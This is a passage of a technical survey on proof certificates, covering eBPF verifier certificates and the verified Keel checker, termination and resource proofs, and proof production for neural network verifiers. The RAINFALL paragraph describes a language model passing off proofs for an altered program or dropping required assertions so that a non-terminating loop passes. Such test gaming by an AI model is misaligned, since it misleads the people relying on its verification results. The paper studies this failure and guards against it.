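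The verifier works out that the starting position and the length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, concludes that the second write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. It lacks the fact that the position and length always add up to 800.

The eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, lets a user supply such facts. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed it to the Linux developers. When the verifier gets stuck, it writes down the condition P under which the program reaches the difficult instruction and the safety condition C that it could not establish. It then asks for a proof that

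P ∧ ¬C

has no solution. A solver called cvc5 searches for the proof outside the kernel, where nobody has to trust it. The kernel checks the result and, if the proof is valid, continues its analysis with the new fact.

In the buffer example, C is n + (800 − n) ≤ 800. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps show that n is unchanged when the program converts it from 32 bits to 64 and back. Other steps simplify n + (800 − n) to 800. The proof then derives that 800 is not greater than 800, which contradicts ¬C.

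This certificate is small partly because it proves only one property of one program path, while the ordinary verifier checks the rest of the program. It is still the kind of certificate that Necula and Lee had in mind, but the kernel requires it only when its own analysis fails.

### How large the proofs get

Sun reports that BCF got 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

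An argument that a person can follow in a few sentences can take hundreds of steps in a machine-checkable proof. One of Sun's examples shifts an unknown 32-bit number right by 31 places, copying the sign bit, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of that result and −134, which gives 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the outcome is −136, so it never runs. Sun reports a proof of this that has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

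The length of these proofs depends largely on which steps the checker accepts. Sun notes that, in theory, two rules would be enough for any proof of this kind. One replaces a number with its bits, and the other, resolution, combines two clauses into a third. BCF's checker supports 50 rules because the extra ones make proofs shorter. The trade-off between a simple checker and concise proofs, described in the first section, explains why the checker grew to about 5,000 lines.

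Even local conditions may need long proofs. Suppose a program scrambles its input with a complicated function and makes a forbidden write only if the result equals a certain number. Proving that the write never happens may be as hard as proving that the 40-bit circuit from the first section never switches on its output wire. Memory-safety proofs are usually short because programmers rarely write such code. A bounds test a few lines earlier or a simple sum, as in the buffer example, is usually enough to show that an access is safe.

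Proofs about whole programs have had mixed results. An earlier project, ExoBPF, also tried proof-carrying code for eBPF, but according to Cai and colleagues, its proofs were very large and the team disbanded the project. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, asks the programmer to annotate the source code and uses a compiler that carries the annotations and proofs down to the kernel's instruction set. In one example, a program adds 1 to x when 0 ≤ x < 100, and the solver's proof that x is then between 0 and 100 is 138 lines long. But VEP can certify more than memory safety, including that a program computes what its author specified.

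*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a conference abstract from the Technical University of Munich, proposes a narrower certificate language built around facts that eBPF programs commonly need. For a loop over a packet, the certificate might state how the loop counter, the current position and the end of the packet are related. The kernel would check that this relation holds on entry (the start condition), still holds after each pass (step) and makes every access safe (exclusion). Fink and his colleagues have a prototype for a subset of eBPF, and their early experiments suggest that it does particularly well on larger programs, where the existing verifier spends much of its time exploring paths.

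### Thirteen bugs in the BCF checker

BCF lets outsiders submit proofs to the kernel, so its safety depends on a checker that withstands deliberately malformed ones. Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs when they tried to formalise this checker, and showed that forged certificates could get unsafe programs accepted. The bugs were of four kinds:

- One bug left certain proof steps unchecked. The checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the certificate stated.
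- Six were unsound rules. One of them, about comparing products, holds for ordinary whole numbers but fails for machine numbers, because large products wrap around.
- Four were missing checks, such as a rule for true-or-false values that also accepted numbers.
- Two were memory errors in the checker itself, including a write past the end of an array.

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the steps in valid certificates for 361 test programs, and one occurs in the proof for the 800-byte buffer. A valid proof passes whether or not the checker examines these steps, so tests on valid proofs could not reveal the fault. Sun had tested the checker on a benchmark of proofs from cvc5, and tools that look for memory errors had reported none.

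The bugs also show that BCF's checker can make the unsafe memory accesses that BCF is meant to keep out of the kernel, because the checker is a C program running in the kernel. The checker therefore needs a proof of memory safety as well as a proof that its logic is sound.

### A proof about the checker

Keel is Cai and colleagues' replacement for the BCF checker. It reads the same certificates, but comes with a machine-checked Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if P ∧ ¬C has no solution.

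The proof has two main layers. Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved it sound using an invariant. The invariant is that every conclusion reached so far follows from the formula the certificate is meant to refute, and each of the 50 rules preserves it. If the checker reaches "false", then "false" follows from the formula, so the formula has no solution.

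The kernel cannot run Lean programs, so the second layer covers a C version of about 6,600 lines. Cai and colleagues proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that the C version makes no invalid memory accesses, frees all the memory it allocates, and stays within fixed time and memory budgets.

Many of the rules are algebraic identities, which Keel stores in a table. A developer can extend the table by proving a new identity, without changing the checker. Cai and colleagues added 13 identities this way, with a median of 35 lines of Lean per identity. They found the faulty rule about products when they could not prove the corresponding identity. Keel's version of the rule requires enough bits to hold the full product.

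The verified checker, Keel, is no slower than the one it replaces. In the kernel, 98.6% of the certificates take about 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker. The other 1.4% have a median size of 5.4 KB, and Keel checks them in a median of 55 microseconds, compared with 110 for the old checker. Most of the gain comes from storing each expression only once, so that Keel can test whether two are equal by comparing two numbers, and from keeping all expressions in one array instead of allocating memory for each one separately. The largest certificate that both checkers accept is 5.6 MB, and in a test outside the kernel Keel checked it 8.1 times faster.

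Keel's soundness did not make it reject any useful certificates in these tests. Out of 1,891 certificates, it accepted all 1,522 that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. With either checker installed, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files from real projects and the BCF test suite.

### One large proof and many small ones

The proof that connects Keel's C code to its Lean version is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of its resource limits adds another 12,863. Lean checks these proofs once, before anyone installs Keel, and the kernel never processes them. The 852-byte certificate for the buffer program is a different kind of proof. Every program that needs BCF comes with its own small certificates, which the kernel checks as it loads the program. A proof of 52,398 lines would be impractical to attach to every network filter, but it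 is reasonable for a checker that may run on many machines.

Cai and colleagues chose Keel's design and main theorems, then used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the Lean proofs and much of the checker. They also used the tools to compare BCF's C code with the specification. They say that they do not rely on the tools for the proofs' correctness, because Lean checks every proof. Separating prover from checker means that Keel's users do not have to trust Claude or Gemini, just as the kernel does not have to trust cvc5. Users do have to trust Lean, even though bugs were found in its proof checker over the summer of 2026.

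They also have to trust the formal account of machine arithmetic, the assumptions about how the Linux kernel's own functions behave, the C compiler, a 268-line program that prints the C code and, above all, the eBPF verifier. The verifier selects which accesses need a proof and generates the formula P ∧ ¬C, so if it leaves out a dangerous case, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong claim. A certificate for the whole program, like the one Fink proposes, would take over more of the verifier's work. The kernel would then need an explicit safety policy for every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold. Fink considers defining that policy, and keeping it up to date as Linux changes, a central problem of the design.

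## Termination, other liveness properties and resource bounds

Termination is a liveness property, and an invariant alone cannot prove it. A packet filter can loop forever without accessing forbidden memory, so a kernel that required only a proof of memory safety would accept such a filter and then hang. The proof checker must also terminate, as well as be sound, because the kernel waits for it to finish.

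### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is then a set of runs, and the two kinds have exact definitions:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
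- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For a sorting routine, "it returns the list in order" splits into the safety property "it never returns a list that is out of order" and the liveness property "it eventually returns". A routine that loops forever satisfies the safety property, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the liveness property.

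Any property P is the conjunction of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a run in P. S is a safety property, and it includes all of P. Let L contain the runs in P together with all runs outside S. A run in both S and L must be in P, so P is their conjunction. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

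Claims about single runs need only two kinds of argument. Alpern and Schneider use invariants to prove safety and measures that cannot decrease forever to prove liveness. Their theorem does not cover properties that compare two runs, because such properties are not sets of single runs.

### What a ranking function adds

If a system has an inductive invariant I, then I is still an inductive invariant when the system is also allowed to do nothing in any state. The start and exclusion conditions stay the same, and the step condition still holds because a step that changes nothing cannot make I false. The same invariant therefore certifies a system that can idle forever, so those three conditions alone cannot show that the original system makes progress.

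A ranking function f supplies the missing part. It gives each state a whole number, 0 or more, that falls with every step:

I(x) ∧ T(x, x′) → f(x) > f(x′)

Because f falls at every step, a program that starts with f at 7 stops after at most 7 steps. As with an invariant, the checker examines single steps, and it can skip states outside the invariant I, because no run can reach them. The values of f must be whole numbers, or something else that cannot keep falling forever. Fractions would not work, because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on can keep falling without ever going below 0.

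### A loop that needs two numbers

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a loop with two variables, x and y, which can start as any integers. While x > 0, the loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x cannot serve as the ranking function.

No other linear formula works. One iteration lowers ax + by + c by ay − b. This amount can be positive for both large positive and large negative values of y only if a is 0. Then b must be negative, so by + c drops below 0 once y is large enough, even though the loop may still be running.

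A pair of numbers (p, q) does work. Let p be 1 − y while y ≤ 0, and 0 afterwards. Let q be x, or 0 if x is negative. Compare pairs as a dictionary compares words: the first number decides, and the second matters only when the first numbers are equal. Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, the loop goes through these states:

| Iterations done | x | y | (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | (3, 3) |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | (2, 5) |
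| 2 | 6 | 0 | (1, 6) |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | (0, 6) |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | (0, 5) |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | (0, 0) |

The second number, q, rises from 3 to 6, but only when the first number, p, falls. Such a pair cannot fall forever, because p can fall only finitely many times, and after its last fall q can fall only finitely many times too.

The checker must verify two cases, which cover every starting point. If y ≤ 0, an iteration lowers p by 1. If y > 0, p stays at 0 and x falls by y, which is at least 1. Starting from x = 1 and y = −1,000,000, the loop runs for 2,000,002 iterations, but the certificate stays the same length. Li and colleagues assume ideal integers. In C the variables could overflow, and a separate safety proof has to rule that out.

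### Which terminating programs have certificates

If a program halts on a given input, the run itself is a finite certificate, which a checker can replay step by step. But this certificate may be far from compact. A few lines of code that count through every 80-bit number halt only after as many steps as the brute-force search of the 80-bit circuit in the first section. In general, no computable function of a program's length limits how long a halting run can be.

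Halting on every input is a harder claim. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that every deterministic program that always halts still has a ranking function, the number of steps remaining. But the checker also needs a proof that this number is finite for every input, which amounts to proving that the program always halts.

No fixed, sound proof system can supply that proof in every case. If such a system had a certificate for every program that takes a whole number, always halts and returns a whole number, a computer could list these programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on by checking all possible certificates in order of length. A program D could then take an input n, find Pₙ, run it on n and return the result plus 1. D would always halt, because every program on the list does, so D would be on the list too, say as Pₖ. D's answer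 on input k would then equal itself plus 1, which is impossible.

For any sound system, the program D built from its list of certified programs always halts but has no certificate in that system. A stronger system that can prove the first one sound can certify D, but the same construction gives another halting program that the stronger system cannot certify.

### Language models as provers of termination

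Programs like D are rare in practice, and the usual difficulty is finding the ranking function. Li and colleagues built RAINFALL, a tool in which a language model fills four marked gaps in a C program. The added code records the ranking value before and after each iteration and asserts that it decreases. An existing verifier, UAutomizer, then checks the assertions, which turns the termination proof into a safety check.

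Some of the model's mistakes look like proofs. On the two-variable loop, for example, it could replace "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x" and offer x as the ranking function, which would prove that the altered program terminates, not the original. It could also leave out the assertion that the second number falls, which would let a version of the loop that never ends pass. RAINFALL therefore compares the program with the original and checks that no required assertion is missing before it calls the verifier.

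Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category in the 2026 software verification competition, solved 22 fewer, and the two tools together solved 346. The programs are single loops from public test suites, so the model may have seen them in training. That would affect only how it found the answers, because the verifier checked each one.

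RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs in one suite. For three of those, the model had found a valid ranking function, but UAutomizer needed more than the one minute allowed to confirm it. A ranking function, like an invariant, is a compact certificate only if the proof that it works is also short.

### Deadlines

A deadline turns termination into a safety property, as it did for the printer in the first section. A counter n starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every step, and any state where n exceeds N is bad. The property to prove is then that the program stops within N steps, rather than that it eventually stops.

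A ranking function with whole-number values converts directly into an inductive invariant for the new claim:

n + f(x) ≤ N

The start condition holds if f is at most N in every starting state. The step condition holds because n rises by 1 while f falls by at least 1. Since f is never negative, n cannot exceed N.

A pair in dictionary order needs more work, because it doesn't limit how far the second number jumps when the first one falls. In the two-variable loop, the first phase takes 1 − y iterations if y starts at 0 or below, and it raises x by |y|(|y| + 1)/2. After that, x falls by at least 1 each time. If x starts positive, this gives

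N = (1 − y) + x + |y|(|y| + 1)/2

For x = 3 and y = −2, the formula gives a bound of 9 iterations, and the loop takes 6. For x = 1 and y = −1,000,000, it gives about 500 billion, but the loop takes 2,000,002, so an easy proof can give a very loose bound.

The bound here depends on the starting values, and no single N covers them all. Useful deadlines usually also depend on the input, limiting time or memory as a function of its size.

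### Potential attached to data

Automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA) derives resource bounds from a program's types. It assigns each piece of data a quantity called potential, which the program's steps use up. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) gives the basic argument. If the potential never becomes negative and each step lowers it by at least the amount of resource the step uses, then total resource use is at most the initial potential. When every step uses one unit, the potential is a ranking function.

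In *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026) illustrate the method with a function that computes the squared distance between two points, each stored as a list of coordinates. The function takes one coordinate from each list, then calls itself on the rest until either list runs out. If it uses 1 unit of a resource per pair of coordinates, it uses 3 units on lists of lengths 3 and 5.

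Suppose each element of the first list carries potential q₁ and each element of the second q₂. Handling a pair of elements releases q₁ + q₂, which has to cover the cost of 1, so the typing rules require

q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1

Putting all the potential on the first list gives a bound of 3, putting it all on the second gives 5, and an even split gives 4. All three bounds are valid, and which is best depends on the rest of the program. Because the constraints are linear, a standard linear-programming solver can choose the values. The type derivation is the certificate, and a checker only has to confirm that each local rule holds, without solving the constraints.

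The method can also use potential that a program leaves unused. Suppose a program calls this function to compare n vectors with a point p, and each call uses 1 unit of resource on top of what the function itself uses. If p has too few coordinates, the function raises an exception, and handling it uses 1 more unit. Counting the handler on every call gives a bound of 2n plus the total length of the vectors. But the exception occurs only when a vector is longer than p, so at least one of that vector's elements still has its unit of potential. That unit can cover the handler, which lowers the bound to n plus the total length. In Chu and colleagues' type system, each handler specifies how much potential an exception must carry. They tested it on 20 programs, 14 of which existing techniques could not analyze.

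AARA cannot find a bound for every program that has one, since the general problem is undecidable. Its bounds on peak use can also be quite loose, according to *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (2021). The certificate states the bound in the cost model's units, so a limit in seconds requires a further argument about the machine.

### Budgets written into the program

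The other approach is to build the limit into the code. Cai and colleagues did this for Keel, because otherwise anyone who can submit a certificate could try to stall the kernel with it. A certificate might define x₁ as x₀ + x₀, x₂ as x₁ + x₁, and so on. Forty such definitions take about 500 bytes, but the last one, written out in full, contains 2^40 copies of x₀. A checker that visited every copy would run for a very long time.

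Let B be the combined size, in bytes, of the certificate and the formula it is meant to refute. Keel starts with a work budget and a memory budget, each a linear function of B. It pays before every operation whose cost depends on the input:

- A loop with k iterations costs k units of work.
- Adding a term with m operands costs 1 + m units of work.
- Every extra probe of the hash table, which Keel uses to find terms it has already stored, costs at least one unit of work.
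- Enlarging an array to n entries costs n units from both budgets.

If a budget is too low for the next payment, Keel rejects the certificate.

The proof treats the remaining budget as potential. It measures time T in ticks, roughly one per basic operation, with extra ticks for copying or allocating memory. Let R be the largest number of ticks that one unit of work has to cover. A function F also runs some code whose length doesn't depend on the input, and the proof gives that code a fixed allowance A. Cai and colleagues show that every call of F satisfies

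T ≤ R × (work before − work after) + A

The proof starts with single statements, then covers functions that call no others, and so on up to the whole checker. Keel can never do more work than its initial allowance, which is linear in B, so its total running time is also linear in B. A similar argument limits the total number of bytes Keel allocates, including those it later frees, so the limit also covers peak memory use.

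The proof needs no assumptions about the hash table's performance or the terms' shape. Even if every lookup collided with another entry, each extra probe would count toward the work limit, and Keel would stop when it reached that limit.

Keel gives up completeness, since it might reject a valid certificate that would take too much work to check. Cai and colleagues have no theorem that rules this out. In their tests, Keel rejected no certificate for exhausting a budget. Removing the counters made it only 2% faster on the ten largest certificates.

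### Promises that never expire

Some systems, such as print servers, should run indefinitely, but every document sent to a print server should eventually print. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reduces such claims to a question about a monitor, a small automaton that runs beside the system and checks for violations. A run breaks the claim only if the monitor can visit certain marked states infinitely often. The ranking function must never rise and must fall on every step from a marked state, so the monitor can visit these states only finitely often and the claim holds.

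For the print server, the monitor picks one document at some point and stays in a marked state until that document has printed. Suppose the queue holds at most 200 pages and the printer prints one page per step, in order of arrival. The ranking function is 200 until the monitor picks a document. After that, it is the number of pages left to print through the end of that document. Each step of waiting lowers it by 1, so the wait must end. If urgent documents could jump the queue, this value might rise, and the check would fail at that step.

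Giacobbe and colleagues train a neural network on random runs of a hardware design to serve as the ranking function. They round its weights so that a solver can efficiently check both conditions for every possible step. On 194 hardware problems, with time limits of up to five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the leading commercial model checker. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this combination of a proof rule and a learned certificate a "neural proof" and applies it to physical systems under computer control.

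### Systems that involve chance

In a random system, a ranking function may rise on an unlucky step, so the condition has to concern averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A ranking supermartingale is never negative and, until the process stops, falls on average by at least some fixed δ > 0:

E[f(x′) | x] ≤ f(x) − δ

The process then stops with probability 1, after at most f(x₀)/δ steps on average. For example, a gambler starts with $10 and each round wins $1 with probability 1/3 or loses $1 with probability 2/3. The average loss is a third of a dollar per round, so the expected time to ruin is at most 30 rounds. Potential can bound average resource use in the same way. *Bounded Expectations* (2017) uses it to derive such bounds for probabilistic programs, and the derivation is the certificate.

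This rule misses some processes that stop with probability 1. With a fair coin, the gambler still goes broke eventually, but the expected time is infinite. A ranking supermartingale exists only if the expected time is finite, so this process has none.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) extends the example to a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin while solvent, but wins each bet with probability only (1 − ε)/2 while in debt. The claim is that the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there forever. If ε is 0.2, a gambler who owes $1 becomes solvent again with probability 2/3, and one who owes $10 does so with probability of about 1.7%. Every return to solvency leads back into debt, with at least a one-in-three chance of never getting out, so the claim holds with probability 1. It would not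 hold with probability 1 if it set a deadline, because a lucky streak can last for any number of rounds.

This claim belongs to the ω-regular properties, a broad class built from statements that one event happens only finitely often or another happens infinitely often. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) introduced the first supermartingale certificates that such a property holds with at least a given probability in systems with infinitely many states. Abate and Ichtchenko split each ω-regular claim into safety claims and claims that the system eventually enters certain regions, much as Alpern and Schneider split properties of single runs. For systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Abate and Ichtchenko's rules are complete when the property holds with probability 1. When the probability is lower, the rules can certify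 a value as close to the true one as desired.

"Complete" here means that suitable functions exist, in the same sense that "steps remaining" exists for every program that always halts. Ordinary programs are random systems in which every probability is 0 or 1, so the argument about program D applies to random systems too. For any fixed checker, some random systems satisfy the claims made about them but have no certificate that the checker can verify.

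## Neural networks over a bounded input region and in control loops

Invariants and ranking functions reduce a claim about long runs to a claim about single steps, but checking even one step can be hard when a neural network computes it. The difficulty is easiest to see with a network that runs only once.

A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

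ReLU(s) = max(s, 0)

A neuron is active and outputs s when s is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when s is negative.

A verification query is the question of whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and selects one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example property that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The input region for this property is defined by an interval for each measurement, and the forbidden outputs are those that select "clear of conflict".

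### A violation has a short witness

As with the 40-bit circuit from the first section, an input that gives a forbidden output certifies that the network is unsafe, and the hard part is proving that no such input exists. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, even if every neuron is a ReLU and the region and forbidden set are simple bounds. If every safe network had a compact proof of safety, NP would therefore equal coNP.

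The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can simulate the circuit. If a and b are bits, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − a is a NOT gate. The network's inputs are real numbers, so the query has to rule out non-bit values such as 0.5. For b between 0 and 1, b − ReLU(2b − 1) equals the smaller of b and 1 − b, which is 0 only when b is 0 or 1. The query can add this expression as an extra output for each input and treat an output as forbidden only if all the extra outputs are 0. The resulting network has one neuron for each AND gate and one for each input bit, and proving it safe is as hard as proving the circuit harmless.

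A particular network can still have a short proof.

### Case splits and Farkas vectors

Consider a network with one input, x, between 0 and 2, and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The claim y ≤ 1 is true because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Interval bounds are too crude to show this. They limit the first neuron's output to at most 2 and the second's to at least 0, which gives only y ≤ 2. They don't capture that the second neuron outputs 1 when the first outputs 2.

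A case split recovers the missing information. Since x is never negative, the first neuron always outputs x. The second neuron, whose output we can call f, has two phases:

- If it is inactive, x ≤ 1 and f = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If it is active, f = x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Within each case, all the constraints are linear, and linear constraints have a simple kind of certificate. Write them as a list of inequalities, Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. A Farkas vector λ gives each inequality a multiplier, such that

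λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

If the checker multiplies each inequality by its number and adds the results, the variables cancel and leave the false statement that 0 is at most a negative number, so the constraints have no solution. If one of the inequalities is strict and has a positive multiplier, 0 < 0 is enough.

To prove y ≤ 1, the prover assumes y > 1, or equivalently −y < −1. In the inactive case, adding −y < −1 to x ≤ 1 and y − x = 0 gives 0 < 0. In the active case, adding it to y − x + f = 0 and x − f = 1 also gives 0 < 0. All the multipliers in both sums are 1.

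The full certificate is a tree. Each internal node splits on one neuron, and each leaf contains a Farkas vector. The checker confirms that the root matches the original query, that the two branches below each split cover both phases of the neuron, and that each leaf's vector gives a contradiction.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a list of linear constraints has no solution. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, shows that the vector never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (December 2025) shows that the time needed to check one is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions involved. The certificate for a single leaf is therefore compact, but a tree can have a huge number of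 leaves.

### Thirty copies of the same function

Suppose a network has 30 inputs, applies the function above to each and adds up the results. The claim to prove is that the sum is at most 30. If the proof uses only interval bounds for neurons it hasn't split on, one unsplit term can contribute 2 to the bound, which raises it to 31. Every branch therefore has to split on all 30 terms, so the tree has 2^30 leaves, or about 1.07 billion.

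The terms are independent, so most of this work is repetition. A prover could instead prove a lemma for each term, stating that the term is at most 1. Each lemma needs two leaves, so the whole proof needs 60 leaves and one addition.

For this function, a better inequality removes the splits altogether. ReLU(s) is never less than s, so f ≥ x − 1, and therefore y = x − f ≤ 1. One Farkas vector can combine 30 copies of this argument. Gokavarapu describes the strongest linear constraints that hold for a neuron when the only other information is that s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u:

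z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Here z is the neuron's output. On a graph of z against s, the points that satisfy these constraints form a filled triangle around the bent line of the ReLU.

The triangle isn't always enough. Take this function on the interval from −1 to 1:

y = |x| − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(−2x − 1)

A network can compute |x| as 2·ReLU(x) − x. The graph of y has two peaks of height ½, at x = −½ and x = ½, and dips to 0 between them. At x = 0, the triangle for ReLU(x) allows an output as high as ½. The computed value of |x| can then be as high as 1, so the best bound without a split is y ≤ 1. After a split on the sign of x, the case x ≥ 0 gives both y ≤ x and y ≤ x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. Averaging these inequalities gives y ≤ ½, and the case x ≤ 0 is symmetric. To prove that the sum of 30 copies of this function is at most 15, a tree of splits needs at least 2^30 leaves even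 with the triangles, while separate lemmas for each copy still need only 60 leaves in total.

As with the 40 lamps, the length of the certificate depends on what the proof language can express. The lemmas in Isac and colleagues' format could not express the 60-leaf proof, because each lemma consists of Farkas vectors and one of a fixed set of rules for tightening a bound, with no case splits of its own.

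### Proofs from a working verifier

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with a solver for linear constraints. The solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a proof of each step would use too much memory. Marabou instead keeps one vector to justify each variable's current lower bound and another to justify its upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change. It records bounds that depend on the bend in a ReLU as lemmas.

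The Marabou verifier was tested on four properties of each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 180 queries. It reported no violation for 113 of them, and the proofs for these together had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

The checker rejected 77 of the leaves. Another solver, cvc5, then showed that none of the 77 cases had a solution, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's conclusions were therefore right, and only some of its vectors were wrong. A certificate can be repaired this way one leaf at a time, without repeating the whole search.

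Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2^300 conceivable combinations of phases. A proof with thousands of leaves is tiny in comparison but still a large file. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that many stored lemmas are not used in the final proof. Their method finds the lemmas that a leaf's Farkas vector uses, then the lemmas that those use, and so on. It can delete any lemma it never reaches.

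A second step removes lemmas that the proof doesn't need. A vector in Marabou's format proves a contradiction by showing that a quantity that must equal 0 has a negative upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, this bound is −2. If the proof drops one lemma and uses the weaker original bound instead, the result is −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed.

The best version of the method made proofs 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30–88%. It added 7–20% to the verifier's running time, though one benchmark became slightly faster. Size here means the number of vectors in the proof, counting both leaves and lemmas:

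| Networks | Neurons | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wine classifier | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Certificates for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
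| Image classifier | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 |

The image classifier's proofs have few vectors but take by far the longest to check. Each vector has an entry for every equation in the network, so larger networks have longer vectors. Finding these proofs took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking them before minimization took longer than that.

Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more queries. The original version exhausted its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With only the first step of the method, the verifier never ran out of memory and proved 107 queries safe, up from 82. It hit the five-hour time limit on another 29.

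These figures show roughly what scale proof-producing verification has reached. The tests included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well (VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition). The largest network tested was the image classifier, with 1,750 neurons. The proofs don't yet cover some of the verifiers' time-saving techniques, such as abstract interpretation, which passes a whole set of possible values through the network at once. They also require activation functions made of straight-line segments, which most large language models don't use.

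### Exact arithmetic and verified checkers

Verifiers use floating-point numbers, which introduce small rounding errors, because exact fractions would be too slow. These errors are harmless while the solver searches for a proof, but they can make the proof itself invalid. Gokavarapu lets the solver round, then exports each certificate as a vector of exact fractions, which the checker multiplies and adds without rounding.

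A rounded Farkas vector will often fail the condition λᵀA = 0, because the variables must cancel exactly. Marabou's format tolerates small rounding errors. The network's equations have the form AV = 0, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The certificate is any vector w for which the largest possible value of wᵀAV within those bounds is negative. If rounding leaves a small multiple of some variable in wᵀAV, the checker uses that variable's bound when computing the maximum, and the proof still works unless the maximum was already very close to zero.

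The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that itself used floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). An early version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, but it checked each ACAS Xu proof they tried in less than 40 minutes.

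In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) then proved the core of the new checker correct. The proof needed only the easier half of Farkas's lemma, which states that if a suitable vector exists, the constraints have no solution. The converse concerns completeness. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles case splits and bound tightening, but had not yet proved the whole program correct.

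### What a robustness certificate leaves open

Many queries concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer much. For an image classifier, the region usually contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel. The forbidden outputs are those that put the image in a different class.

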